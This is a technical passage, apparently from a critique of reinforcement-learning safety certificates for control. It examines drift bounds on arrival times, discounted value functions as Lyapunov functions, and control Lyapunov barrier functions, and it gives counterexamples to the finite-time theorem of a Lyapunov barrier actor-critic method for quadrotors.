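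Outside the disc, a fall by the fraction λ is a fall of at least λℓ, so the constant-fall bound also applies. Here it gives 3/0.03 = 100 steps. The logarithmic bound is tighter because it includes the larger falls far from the target.

### Expected arrival time in random systems

With random transitions, V can rise on some steps even under a good policy, so the condition asks only for a fall on average. Assume that V ≥ 0 and that in every state outside the goal

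E[V(next state)] ≤ V(present state) − ε.

Then the expected arrival time satisfies E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/ε.

Lengler (2017), in *Drift Analysis*, gives a short proof. Set V to 0 from arrival onwards, which can only lower it. At step t, the average of V over all runs falls by at least ε times P(T > t), the probability that the agent has not yet arrived. The average starts at V(x₀) and never becomes negative, so the total fall is at most V(x₀):

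ε(P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + …) ≤ V(x₀).

The sum in brackets equals E[T].

Lengler traces the result at least to Tweedie in 1976 and notes that people have rediscovered it many times. Computer scientists use it to prove that randomized programs terminate, and call V a *ranking supermartingale*. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) credits the concept to Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan in 2013. Lengler states the theorem for finitely many values of V, but Kötzing and Krejca (2018), in *First-Hitting Times Under Additive Drift*, show that the upper bound requires only that the process be nonnegative, so it also covers robots with continuous states.

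An example from Kötzing (2024), in *Theory of Stochastic Drift*, shows that the bound V(x₀)/ε can fail when V can be negative. A process starts at 1 and arrives when it is at or below 0. At each step it jumps to 1 − n with probability 1/n and otherwise stays where it is. It falls by 1 per step on average, so V(x₀)/ε is 1, but the expected arrival time is n. *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* (2016) instead uses the bound (V(x₀) − K)/ε, where K is a lower bound on V. With K = 1 − n, this bound equals n.

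An expected time is not yet a deadline. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its average,

P(T > N) ≤ V(x₀)/(εN).

In the sticky corridor, where the agent moves with probability one half at each step, the cell number falls by 0.5 on average. The expected arrival time from cell 7 is therefore at most 14 steps, which is also the true value. Markov's inequality gives a deadline of 280 steps for a late-arrival risk of at most 5%, although 21 steps are enough.

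The inequality is so loose because it ignores the size of the individual steps. If the change in V always lies in an interval of width w, *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* obtains an exponential bound from Hoeffding's inequality. Counting steps from zero, it is

P(T > N) ≤ exp(−2(εN − V(x₀))²/(Nw²)) when εN > V(x₀).

The cell number either stays the same or falls by 1, so w = 1, and the 5% deadline drops to 27 steps.

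A proportional fall gives an exponential bound without any limit on the size of the steps. If V falls on average by at least a fraction λ until it is below ℓ, Kötzing's multiplicative drift theorem, with V measured in units of ℓ, gives

E[T] ≤ (1 + ln(V(x₀)/ℓ))/λ,

and the probability of needing more than (k + ln(V(x₀)/ℓ))/λ steps is at most e⁻ᵏ. A robot that covers a tenth of the remaining distance only on average therefore gets from 3 metres to within 0.3 metres in at most 33 steps on average, and within 53 steps with at least 95% probability.

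The safety half of the deterministic proof fails when V falls only on average. V can still rise above α on some runs, and a condition that applies only where V ≤ β stops applying once the agent leaves that region. If some runs end in an absorbing unsafe set, V can't keep falling there, so T must count the steps until the agent reaches either the goal or the unsafe set. The probability of each outcome then needs a separate bound.

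### When a discounted value function falls

It would be convenient if the value function V from training always satisfied a decrease condition, but discounting prevents this. The recursion for V is V(s) = c(s) + γE[V(s′)], where c(s) is the cost of the present step and s′ is the next state. Rearranging it gives the expected change:

E[V(s′)] − V(s) = (1 − γ)E[V(s′)] − c(s).

The value therefore falls on average only where c(s) > (1 − γ)E[V(s′)], or equivalently where c(s) > (1 − γ)V(s). The right-hand side of the second inequality is a weighted average of all the costs from s onwards, so V falls on average where the current cost exceeds this average and rises where larger costs lie ahead.

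Without discounting, V would fall by exactly c(s) at each step. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) therefore lists no discounting, an absorbing target, and a positive cost outside the target among the conditions under which an optimal value function can serve as a Lyapunov function.

In the corridor with γ = 0.9, V(k) = 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ) for cells 0 to 7, and the value falls by 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ on the step from cell k to cell k − 1. The smallest fall on the path from cell 7 to cell 0 is the first, 0.531. Dividing V(7) = 5.217 by this fall gives a time bound of 9.8 steps, while the agent takes 7. With a terminal cost of C = 1.1, just above the 1.09 that the terminal-cost lemma requires, the value rises on the way into the pit, from 10.81 in cell 8 to 10.9 in cell 9 and 11 in cell 10.

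With C = 0.6, the threshold still separates successes from failures, but the value falls from 6.76 to 6.4 to 6 as the agent slides into the pit. A falling value therefore shows that the agent is approaching the goal only if the value is also below the threshold.

The time bound grows quickly in longer corridors, because the first decrease shrinks exponentially with the distance. From 100 cells away, the bound is about 339,000 steps with γ = 0.9 and 171 with γ = 0.99. Choosing γ so that 1/(1 − γ) is about N helps here, as it does with the terminal cost.

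A minimum cost outside the goal makes the value function a certificate in a deterministic system. Suppose every step outside the goal costs at least c_min > 0, including steps in the unsafe set, and take any β < c_min/(1 − γ). Wherever V ≤ β outside the goal, V falls by at least

ε = (c_min − (1 − γ)β)/γ.

An agent in the absorbing unsafe set incurs a cost of at least c_min at every step forever, so its value is at least c_min/(1 − γ), which exceeds β. All three certificate conditions hold, and the agent can't wait outside the goal forever.

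The value even gives a better deadline than dividing by ε. An agent that takes T steps to arrive pays at least c_min(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), so

T ≤ ln(1 − (1 − γ)V(x₀)/c_min)/ln γ.

In the corridor, this gives exactly 7 steps from cell 7.

For Du and colleagues' quadrotor without noise, c_min is 0.3, the radius of the goal disc. With an exact value function and γ = 0.999, any value below 300 proves arrival, and any value up to 54 proves arrival within the 200 steps of an episode. The limit of 54 is far stricter than their threshold of 2000 and rejects many good starts, since even a direct flight from 2 metres away has a cost above 54.

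*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for random systems. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a target set and 0 elsewhere, so higher values are better. If the expected arrival time is at most H from every state in some region, the value rises on average by at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ per step there. Subtracting the value from 1/(1 − γ) turns this rise into a fall. For the corridor with H = 7, the guaranteed change is only 0.053, a tenth of the true minimum of 0.531, because the formula also covers targets that the agent may leave after arriving.

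The theorem assumes that a policy arrives within some bound H, and shows that its value function is then a certificate. A learned value function is therefore a sensible candidate to check, but the theorem can't show that an untested policy arrives in time. In an endless corridor where the agent always walks home, it arrives from cell k in k steps, so no single H covers every cell. The value function's decrease at cell k is 0.9ᵏ⁻¹, which has no positive lower bound across the corridor.

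### Costs that vanish at the target

When the goal is a single point and the cost shrinks to zero there, the cost has no positive minimum. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies this case for linear systems with quadratic costs. In one example, the uncontrolled system settles at the target, but the controller that minimizes the discounted cost makes it unstable for γ between 0.02 and 0.12. Outside that range the controlled system is stable, but the condition that the cost exceeds (1 − γ)V holds only for γ of at least 0.97. An agent may therefore still arrive when its discounted value function does not decrease. The paper gives an exact stability test that adds to V a quadratic term, and this term may be negative in some directions.

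*Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) gives a continuous-time counterpart for systems with noise. It requires the cost to be at least (ρ + η)V − d, where ρ is the discount rate, for some η > 0 and d ≥ 0. V then falls on average at a rate of at least ηV − d. When d > 0, V can rise near the target, so the condition proves a return towards a region around the target, not arrival at the target.

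*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) adds a learned correction to V and relaxes the decrease condition. V may rise temporarily, provided that a weighted average of its next M values, with weights that average at least 1, is below its present value. The paper illustrates the relaxation with the system x′ = 2x + u, where u is the control and the cost is x² + u². The optimal controller is stable for γ > 1/3, but an earlier one-step test certifies it only for γ > 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers this limit to 0.623, and more steps bring it closer to 1/3.

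With one state variable, V is a multiple of x², so it falls at every step whenever the controller is stable. The gap in this example comes from the one-step test, which uses a sufficient condition instead of the exact next state, so the example doesn't show that the value function itself needs the relaxation. The relaxation could still help in systems with several variables, where V can rise temporarily under a stable controller.

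Long and colleagues prove convergence but don't bound the arrival time, because they don't require V to fall by a minimum amount. If the weighted average of the next M values of V is at least ε below the current value, at least one of those values must be too, so the agent arrives within M·V(x₀)/ε steps. However, V may exceed α in between, so this bound doesn't guarantee safety.

### Barrier functions with a deadline

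Control theorists have another way to obtain a deadline, usually in continuous time. Srinivasan, Coogan and Egerstedt (2018), in *Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Finite Time Control Barrier Certificates*, use a function h that is at least 0 in the target set and negative outside it. In every state, some control input must achieve

dh/dt ≥ −g·sign(h)·|h|^ρ,

with a gain g > 0 and an exponent ρ from 0 up to but not including 1. Outside the target set, h must therefore rise at a rate of at least g|h|^ρ. It follows that |h|^(1−ρ) falls at a rate of at least g(1 − ρ), so a controller that meets the condition reaches the set within

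T = |h(x₀)|^(1−ρ)/(g(1 − ρ)).

The bound also requires ρ to be below 1. If ρ = 1, the required rate shrinks in proportion to |h|, as in many ordinary barrier conditions, and the agent may approach the set forever without reaching it. If ρ = 0, the rate is constant and the bound is the continuous version of V(x₀)/ε. For |h(x₀)| = 3 and g = 1, the arrival-time bound is 3 time units with ρ = 0, about 3.5 with ρ = 0.5 and about 11.2 with ρ = 0.9.

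The condition also keeps the agent in the target set after arrival, unlike the reach-while-avoid certificate. But h doesn't account for obstacles on the way, so Srinivasan and colleagues combine several functions to describe the regions that robots must reach or avoid.

The deadline still depends on the starting state. A *fixed-time* condition removes this dependence by adding a term with an exponent above 1, which forces faster progress far from the goal. For example, if a Lyapunov function satisfies dV/dt ≤ −V^(1/2) − V², the squared term brings V from any starting value to 1 within 1 time unit, and the square root term brings it from 1 to 0 within 2 more, so the agent arrives within 3 time units from any starting state. *Deterministic and Stochastic Fixed-time Stability of Discrete-time Autonomous Systems* (2022) derives fixed-time conditions for discrete-time systems with and without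 noise.

At V = 100, the condition above requires V to fall by more than 10,000 per time unit, but real motors have limited speed. *Fixed-time Control under Spatiotemporal and Input Constraints* (2019) designs controllers that reach a goal set within a chosen time while staying in a safe set, and acknowledges that with limited control input this guarantee can't cover every starting state. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) therefore requires the designer to find both a controller and a set of starting states from which it meets the deadline safely.

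## One function for both the goal and safety

A designer who has a Lyapunov function for the goal and a barrier function for the obstacles can try to use both at once, usually by solving a small optimization problem, a *quadratic program*, at every control step. The program picks the control closest to some preferred one that both lowers the Lyapunov function fast enough and satisfies the barrier condition. Sometimes no control does both, so some designers make safety a hard constraint and progress a soft one, as Meng, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints*. The controller then gives up progress when it can't satisfy both.

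Du and colleagues built a controller of this type for their quadrotor and found that it easily got stuck in front of the wall that shields the target. The wall is 1 metre high and stands between 0.5 and 1 metre to the right of the target, which is at a height of 0.5 metres. If the Lyapunov function is the squared distance to the target and the quadrotor arrives from the right, it can reach the wall's right face at a height of 0.5 metres. There, only moving left would bring it closer, and the barrier condition forbids that. Flying up or down increases the distance, so the program's best solution is to hover.

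A quadrotor that meets the wall at another height can still get closer to the goal by sliding along the face, so it ends up at the same point. To escape, it would have to climb half a metre, which would increase its distance to the goal from 1 to 1.12 metres and violate the Lyapunov condition throughout the climb.

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) find that such unwanted resting points can appear even in a linear system with one convex unsafe set, and derive the conditions under which the points attract nearby trajectories. Tan and Dimarogonas, in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, attribute the difficulty to designing the two functions separately. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, call the two functions *compatible* if every safe state has a control that satisfies both conditions.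 They give an example in which a Lyapunov function and a barrier function both exist but no strictly compatible pair does.

### The conditions for a combined function

A control Lyapunov barrier function (CLBF) replaces the pair with one function V. In the version of Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, some numbers c > 0 and λ > 0 must satisfy five conditions:

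- V = 0 at the goal state.
- V > 0 in every other state.
- V ≤ c in every safe state.
- V > c in every unsafe state.
- In every state except the goal, some control makes V fall at a rate of at least λV.

The first two conditions make V lowest at the goal, as for any Lyapunov function. The next two make c a threshold between safe and unsafe states. V may be above or below c at states in neither group, which allows for irrecoverable states next to an obstacle. If a robot starts in a safe state and always uses a control that meets the last condition, V never rises above c, so the robot stays safe, as with the reach-while-avoid certificate. V also shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), so the robot approaches the goal.

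Romdlony and Jayawardhana (2016) proposed the original version in *Stabilization with guaranteed safety using control Lyapunov-Barrier function*. Their threshold is 0 instead of c, so their function is negative at the goal. The requirement that the function decrease applies only outside the unsafe set, and the function must grow without limit far from the goal. A further condition keeps safe states with positive values away from the edge of the unsafe set. Sontag's formula turns such a function into a continuous controller. According to their theorem, this controller reaches the goal safely from every state outside the unsafe set.

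Dawson and colleagues made V a neural network and trained it to satisfy the conditions at randomly sampled states. They also required that a single control input lower V for several values of uncertain quantities, such as the robot's mass. Their controller still solves a quadratic program, but V is the only certificate, so there is no second condition to conflict with it. In simulation, the controller took a planar quadrotor around obstacles to within 0.3 metres of the goal in 83% of trials. A robust predictive controller did so in 53% or 0% of trials, depending on how often it updated its control.

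Du and colleagues moved the definition to discrete time and random transitions. Their decrease condition is

E[V(s′)] ≤ (1 − λ)V(s)

in every state except the goal, with the threshold ĉ in place of c. Their training data make the unsafe set absorbing, and V can't keep falling there, so the condition must exempt that set, as it does in the theorem that they use for training. They also cite Dawson and colleagues for the claim that any controller that meets the condition is safe, but that argument doesn't carry over to a V that falls only on average.

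### A single round obstacle

Dawson and colleagues' conditions are impossible to satisfy for some simple tasks. Suppose a robot's state is just its position in the plane, and safe states surround an obstacle on all sides. V is above c in the obstacle and at most c in the safe states around it, so it has a peak somewhere in the area these states enclose. The slope of V is zero at the peak, so no control can make V decrease there, and training can't remove this violation. Dawson and colleagues found small violations at scattered states and used a theory of "almost Lyapunov functions" to argue that these cause only temporary overshoots. They also acknowledged that good results in simulation don't replace verification.

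The 2016 definition exempts the unsafe set from the decrease condition, which removes the problem with the peak but leaves a harder one. Suppose a closed ring of robots surrounds a round pillar, the goal is outside the ring, and all the robots use the same continuous controller. Robots that start next to each other stay close for any finite time, so the ring remains a closed loop as it moves. If every robot reached the goal without hitting the pillar, the whole loop would eventually fit in a small disc around the goal. The loop can't get there without crossing the pillar, so at least one robot must hit the pillar or fail to arrive.

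The argument doesn't depend on the controller's design, and it still applies if the robots have velocities as well as positions, since their positions form a loop in the same way. A smooth CLBF that covered every start would yield a continuous controller through Sontag's formula, which the argument rules out, so no such function exists. The function's shape shows the same problem, because raising a hill on the side of a bowl creates a level spot behind the hill, where the hill's slope cancels the bowl's.

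In the preprint *On (the existence of) Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, Braun and Kellett proved a result of this kind and tested the 2016 construction on a robot that can move in any direction. The construction adds a large multiple of a barrier function to a Lyapunov function. When the obstacle was on a diagonal from the goal, the level spot was a saddle, and only robots that started exactly on the diagonal behind the obstacle got stuck. When they moved the obstacle onto an axis, so that a flatter side faced away from the goal, the spot became a local minimum and trapped robots from a whole region, much as the wall trapped Du and colleagues' quadrotor.

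Braun and Kellett's published comment makes a narrower claim. *Comment on "Stabilization with guaranteed safety using Control Lyapunov–Barrier Function"* (2020) shows that the CLBFs used in Propositions 3 and 5 of the 2016 paper cannot exist, and that the paper's examples therefore don't satisfy its own assumptions. Proposition 3 is the construction just described, for a bounded unsafe set. The preprint accepts in principle the theorem that a CLBF yields a safe controller, but objects that the theorem's main assumption can't hold for a bounded unsafe set.

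The 2016 definition is even more restrictive than that. Meng and colleagues show that its last condition requires the function to be exactly 0 along the whole edge of the unsafe set. Since the function also grows without limit far away, that edge must be bounded. In two or more dimensions, either the unsafe set or the safe set must then be bounded, and Braun and Kellett rule out a bounded unsafe set. The definition therefore works only for a bounded safe set, such as a walled room without pillars. This agrees with Mestres and Cortés, who state that no CLBF exists when the safe set is unbounded.

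Mestres and Cortés also show that no strictly compatible pair of functions exists when the unsafe set has a bounded, separate piece. Du and colleagues present the CLBF as a way to avoid conflicts between separate certificates, and it does so where a CLBF exists. But with a free-standing obstacle, neither a CLBF nor a pair of separate functions can cover every starting state.

Du and colleagues' task has no free-standing obstacle. The wall stands on the unsafe zone near the floor, and the other obstacle fills the upper left corner of the flight space, so a ring of quadrotors can't enclose either one without leaving that space. The quadratic-program controller got stuck because of the functions chosen for it, and a continuous controller might still succeed from every recoverable start. The experiment therefore shows that a CLBF can help with the first problem, but it doesn't test the second.

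### Leaving out some starting states

One reply is to give up on some starts. Meng and colleagues take a system whose controller is already fixed and ask when a smooth certificate must exist. Let D be the set of all starts from which the system avoids a closed unsafe set and converges to a bounded target set that is stable, meaning that trajectories that start near it stay near it. They prove that a smooth function V then exists on the whole of D. It is zero exactly on the target, grows without limit towards the edge of D, and satisfies

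dV/dt ≤ −V

everywhere in D. Conversely, any such function proves that the system succeeds from every state in D. The rise at the edge replaces the threshold c, because a trajectory along which V falls can't cross an infinitely high wall.

This is consistent with the argument about the ring. With a round pillar and a suitable continuous controller, D may be the plane minus the pillar and a line of starts behind it. No ring in D can enclose the pillar, because it would have to cross the line. V becomes infinite along this line, so the guaranteed arrival time has no upper limit for starts near it.

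A second theorem covers tasks in which the system must reach a target set in finite time and then stay there. It assumes that the system succeeds under every disturbance up to some size δ, and guarantees that a smooth function exists for every smaller size. Meng and colleagues use the system dx/dt = −x + x² + d to show that such a function may not exist for δ itself. If the disturbance d is always 0.25, the right-hand side equals (x − 0.5)². A system that starts below 0.5, the upper edge of the target, approaches 0.5 and stays in the target. But from any point above 0.5, x grows without bound, so no such function can cover a neighbourhood of the target.

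Their version for systems with a control input assumes that a sufficiently smooth controller already solves the task from the chosen starting states. As printed, the resulting inequality requires one constant control that works in every state, but the proof only establishes a control that depends on the state, which is enough for a controller. None of these theorems shows how to construct V, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

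Mestres and Cortés object that a controller based on V isn't well defined at the edge of D, where V is infinite. A discounted value function with bounded costs can't become infinite, so a critic can't match V exactly. It could represent 1 − e^(−V), which ranks states in the same order and stays below 1, but its guaranteed rate of decrease is only Ve^(−V), which approaches zero near the edge.

For a bounded safe set, Mestres and Cortés obtain a function that stays finite, provided that one controller strictly satisfies the barrier condition and another steers the system to the goal. The second controller presumably has to keep the system in the safe set too, since otherwise a room with a pillar would meet these conditions.

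### Giving up continuity

A discontinuous controller can go left from one side of the line behind the pillar and right from the other, with an arbitrary choice on the line itself. Braun and Kellett propose certificates with sharp edges for this purpose. In their example, the goal is at the origin and a round obstacle of radius 0.5 is centred at (0, 2). Their function is

V = max{ x² + y², 40 − 25(|x| + |y − 2|) }.

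The second term is a diamond-shaped hill over the obstacle. Directly behind the hill, a robot can lower both terms by moving sideways and slightly towards the goal, so V has no level spot outside the goal and the hill.

With a round hill, 40 − 25(x² + (y − 2)²), the function has a level spot at about (0, 3.10). This spot is a saddle, since V is lower at (0.1, 3.099), although Braun and Kellett call it a local minimum. Their conclusion still holds, because no straight move from the spot lowers V at first. The hill must also suit the directions the robot can move in. In another example, with only one control input, they had to make the diamond narrower. They left open whether such a function exists for every system that can reach its goal safely.

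Noisy position measurements can make a discontinuous controller switch back and forth between left and right. A *hybrid* controller stores its last choice and changes sides only after the robot has moved clearly across the line. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) combines Lyapunov and barrier functions in such a controller.

Moving to discrete time lets robots in the ring jump over the pillar between steps, but a jump across its centre must be at least as long as its diameter. Du and colleagues' quadrotor covers at most about 3.5 centimetres per step, so a ring of such quadrotors still couldn't get past a pillar half a metre wide if the controller were continuous. Random actions help more because they push the robot off the line. They can make success very likely from every start, but the pushes could still cancel out until the deadline.

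### A neural critic near the parting line

Trajectories split left and right at the line behind the pillar. With an optimal controller, the critic's continuity causes no difficulty there. The two routes have equal value on the line, so the optimal value function is continuous, with a ridge. A ReLU network can represent this ridge because it is piecewise linear. A smoother network rounds the ridge off and creates a point where the gradient is zero.

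Du and colleagues' policy network causes more trouble. It outputs the average action, to which the controller adds noise. Because this average varies continuously with the state, it can't change from "left" to "right" without passing through actions that do neither.

Suppose that, without noise, the robot hovers on the line at a cost of 2 per step. If it starts slightly off the line, its distance from the line grows by 10% per step until the robot is 25 centimetres away and can pass the pillar. This takes 34 steps from 1 centimetre, 58 from 1 millimetre, and 131 from a thousandth of a millimetre. If the rest of the flight takes 140 steps, a 200-step deadline excludes only starts within about 0.8 millimetres of the line.

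With γ = 0.999, the value on the line is 2000, but a thousandth of a millimetre away the wait adds only about 245. A trained critic will almost certainly miss this spike and classify the line as safe. The error affects very few flights, but it means we can't claim that the threshold is right for every start.

A local minimum is a more serious problem because many starting states lead to it. If a learned policy hovered behind Du and colleagues' wall, 1.05 metres to the right of the target, the cost would be 2.1 per step and the value would be 2100. This is 5% above their threshold of 2000, so a modest error in the critic could make a region of starting states that fail look safe.

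Continuity also matters at the edges of obstacles, where the true value function jumps. Du and colleagues report that their critic classified some unsafe states as safe, for example at the lower right corner of the left obstacle, and suggest that it was due to insufficient exploration. That corner is 0.8 metres directly above the target. A flight from just below the corner to the goal disc takes about 20 steps at full speed and has a total cost of about 11, while the value inside the obstacle is 2000 if the quadrotor incurs the terminal cost once.

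A continuous critic must rise from 11 to 2000 over some distance. Since the threshold is at the top of this slope, the critic reaches it only inside the obstacle, and unsafe states nearer the edge are misclassified as safe. A corner is especially prone to this error because low values surround it on most sides. This explanation fits the reported error at least as well as insufficient exploration does. Lowering the threshold to 1000, as suggested earlier, would move the boundary to about halfway up the slope, though some states on either side of the edge could still be misclassified.

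## The finite-time theorem of the Lyapunov barrier actor-critic

Du and colleagues' method, the *Lyapunov barrier actor-critic* (LBAC), trains the critic together with an *actor*, the network that chooses the actions. Checking a CLBF directly means checking a decrease condition in every state, which requires a model of the quadrotor. The method's main theorem replaces those checks with one inequality between averages that an engineer can estimate from recorded flights. According to the theorem, every flight ends in the goal or the unsafe set within N steps, and the threshold ĉ separates the two outcomes.

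### Conditions and conclusions

A state is *undecided* if it is in neither the goal nor the unsafe set, and *doomed* if it is unsafe or irrecoverable under the current controller. Let c(s) be the expected cost of a step from s under that controller. The cost is a distance to the goal, so it exceeds the tolerance δ in every undecided state.

The theorem assumes a function V and positive constants α₁ to α₄ that satisfy two conditions. The first bounds V on either side of the threshold:

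- α₁c(s) ≤ V(s) < α₂c(s) < ĉ in every state that is not doomed.
- ĉ ≤ V(s) ≤ ĉ + α₃c(s) < (1 + α₃)ĉ in every doomed state.

The second is the decrease condition. Let U(s) equal V(s) in undecided states and 0 in the goal and the unsafe set, and let k(s) equal c(s) in undecided states and 0 elsewhere. Draw a state s at random from the N steps of an episode with a random start, and let s′ be the state that follows it. The condition is

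E[U(s′) − U(s)] < −α₄E[k(s)].

Du and colleagues conclude that an agent starting in a state that is not doomed, with V at most ĉ, comes within δ of the goal in N steps and avoids the unsafe set, where N is the maximum length of an episode. They also conclude that an agent starting in a doomed state, with V above ĉ, enters the unsafe set within N steps.

The first condition needs a small correction. The goal states are not doomed, so the first line applies to them too, and the relabeled training data give them a value of 0. The lower bound then forces c(s) to be 0, while the upper bound forces it to be positive. The proof uses these bounds only in undecided states, so it's enough to require them there.

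### The proof

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent can still be undecided at arbitrarily late times. Du and colleagues then let N go to infinity in the decrease condition. On the left-hand side, each state's value appears once with a plus sign, as a successor, and once with a minus sign, as a present state. Everything cancels except the first and last terms, which leaves

(E[U(s_{N+1})] − E[U(s₁)])/N,

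where s₁ is the starting state. The limit of this is at least 0. The right-hand side is at most −α₄δ times the limiting probability of being undecided. Du and colleagues conclude that this probability is below zero, which is impossible, so there must be a last step at which the agent can be undecided.

The argument uses N in two senses. In the theorem, N is the length of an episode, which is 200 steps for the quadrotor. In the proof, N is the last time the agent has a positive probability of being undecided. If N is 200, the condition covers only the first 200 steps and can't be applied to an infinite average. If N is the last undecided time, a condition on the first N steps assumes that such a time exists, which is what the proof is supposed to show.

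If the condition were assumed for every episode length, with the same α₄, the proof could use the infinite average. But a strict inequality can become an equality in the limit, as 1/N is greater than 0 for every N but has limit 0. The last line of the proof should therefore conclude that the limiting probability is *at most* zero. This is not a contradiction and shows only that the probability of being undecided tends to zero.

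The argument comes from *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with Du and colleagues' paper and has no unsafe set. Its theorem uses "≤" instead of "<", averages over infinite time from the start, and shows only that the expected cost tends to zero. Du and colleagues added the strict inequality and the deadline.

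The older theorem avoids the error, but its condition has little content. Han and colleagues assume that the distribution of states converges to a stationary one, and their infinite average is an average over that distribution. In a stationary distribution, the next state has the same distribution as the present one, so the expected change in any Lyapunov function is zero. The condition then reduces to zero long-run average cost, which is also the theorem's conclusion. Any practical use of the inequality therefore depends on what it implies for finite episodes.

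### Two counterexamples

Suppose there is one undecided state, where the agent stays with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to the goal and remains there. Let the state's cost be 1. Its value is then 2, the expected total cost without discounting. Let δ = 1/2, α₄ = 1/2 and ĉ = 4. The bounds on V hold with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 3. From the undecided state, U falls by 1 on average, which is more than the required α₄c = 1/2. An episode of any length includes this state with positive probability, so the strict inequality holds for every N.

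After t steps, the agent is still undecided with probability 2⁻ᵗ. This probability is about one in a thousand after 10 steps but never zero, so there is no N by which the agent is certain to arrive. The theorem's conclusion fails even though its decrease condition holds for every episode length.

In this example, the agent still arrives eventually with probability 1. If the condition holds for only one episode length, as the theorem's wording allows, the agent may never arrive. An example is the corridor policy that moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5, with γ = 0.9, C = 2 and starts drawn uniformly from cells 1 to 9. The exact discounted values are 1, 1.9 and 2.71 in cells 1 to 3, 10 in cells 4 to 7, 18.1 in cell 8 and 19 in cell 9. With ĉ = 12, α₂ = 11 and α₃ = 7, the bounds on V hold.

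For N = 7, the sum of U over the nine possible starts falls by 42.71, from 82.71 to 40. The agent takes 37 undecided steps over these nine runs, each with a cost of 1. The fall exceeds the total cost of 37, so the decrease condition holds with α₄ = 1. However, the agent never reaches the goal from cells 4 to 7, although their value of 10 is below the threshold and none of them is doomed.

Longer episodes don't solve the problem unless α₄ is fixed in advance. With N = 200, the nine runs include 809 undecided steps, and the condition still holds with α₄ = 0.05. For a given N, some positive α₄ satisfies the condition whenever the average of U is lower at the end of the episode than at the start, and a few successful flights can lower that average while others hover indefinitely.

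### What the averaged condition does imply

The condition still gives a useful inequality. Multiplying it by N and cancelling terms as before gives

α₄(E[k(s₁)] + … + E[k(s_N)]) < E[U(s₁)] − E[U(s_{N+1})] ≤ E[V(s₁)].

The cost exceeds δ in undecided states, so the expected number of undecided steps among the first N is less than E[V(s₁)]/(α₄δ). If the goal and the unsafe set are absorbing, the probability of being undecided can only fall over time. Its value at step N is then no greater than its average over the N steps, and therefore

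P(undecided at step N) < E[V(s₁)]/(α₄δN).

This bound is again Markov's inequality for the arrival time, this time averaged over starting states. It is proportional to 1/N, so it never reaches zero. In the first counterexample, the bound is 0.8 for N = 10, while the true probability is 0.002. In the corridor, it is 1.3 for N = 7, so it does not rule out the four starts from which the agent never arrives.

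If the condition holds for every N with the same α₄, the expected total number of undecided steps is finite, so the agent almost surely reaches one of the two sets. The condition still doesn't give a separate time bound for each starting state. That would require V to fall by enough on average in every undecided state, as in the drift theorem.

The bound is too weak to say anything useful about the quadrotor. By the first inequality above, α₄ can't exceed E[V(s₁)] divided by the expected undecided cost of an episode. Whatever V and α₄ are, the bound on P(undecided) is therefore larger than

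(expected undecided cost of an episode)/(δN).

For the quadrotor, δN is 0.3 × 200 = 60. A direct flight from 2 metres away has a cost of at least 54, so the bound is at least 90% for these flights, even if they all reach the goal. Lowering it to 5% would require episodes of about 3,600 steps, or six minutes, though the flights last only a few seconds.

The training data can also overstate the average fall in V. Relabeling makes the goal absorbing in these data, but a real quadrotor may drift out of the goal disc, and Du and colleagues end episodes early only for crashes. If a flight leaves the goal and comes back, the relabeled data include its second approach, during which V falls, but omit the exit, during which V rises. Cutting each recording at the first arrival would remove this error.

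### The threshold has to tell success from failure

U is 0 in both the goal and the unsafe set, so the decrease condition can hold whether the agent reaches the goal or enters the unsafe set. In the first counterexample, replacing the goal with a pit leaves the inequality unchanged, but the agent now almost surely falls in.

With discounted values, a crash even counts as more progress than a success. In the corridor with C = 2 and the original policy, a walk home from cell 7 lowers U by 5.2 in total, while a slide from cell 8 into the pit lowers it by 18.1. V rises from 18.1 to 19 to 20 during the slide, but U drops to zero at the last step.

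The threshold alone must therefore separate success from failure. But the threshold is part of the theorem's assumptions. The bounds on V are separate for doomed states and other states, so checking them requires knowing from which states the controller will crash. An engineer who knew that wouldn't need the theorem for safety. The safety half of the first conclusion is also true by definition, because a state that isn't doomed is one from which the controller has no chance of entering the unsafe set.

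The second conclusion fails in random systems, because Du and colleagues' formula counts a state as irrecoverable if there is any chance of later entering the unsafe set. Suppose the agent moves from some state to the goal with probability 1/2 and to the unsafe set otherwise. The formula counts this state as irrecoverable, and V can exceed ĉ there, but the agent reaches the goal from it half the time.

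The terminal-cost lemma is meant to ensure that the threshold separates the states. With an exact value function and no randomness, the quadrotor's threshold of 2000 is guaranteed to separate them if C recurs at every step after a crash, but not if the episode ends at the crash.

Each option has a drawback for training. If C recurs, the value of an unsafe state is 2 million, so a 1% error there is 20,000, ten times the threshold. The same network must also represent values below 1 near the goal, but large errors dominate a squared-error loss. If C applies once, the scale is manageable but the guaranteed gap, from 763 to 1,637, is narrow. A threshold of 1,200, in the middle of that gap, would tolerate critic errors of a little over 430 in either direction.

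### The training algorithm

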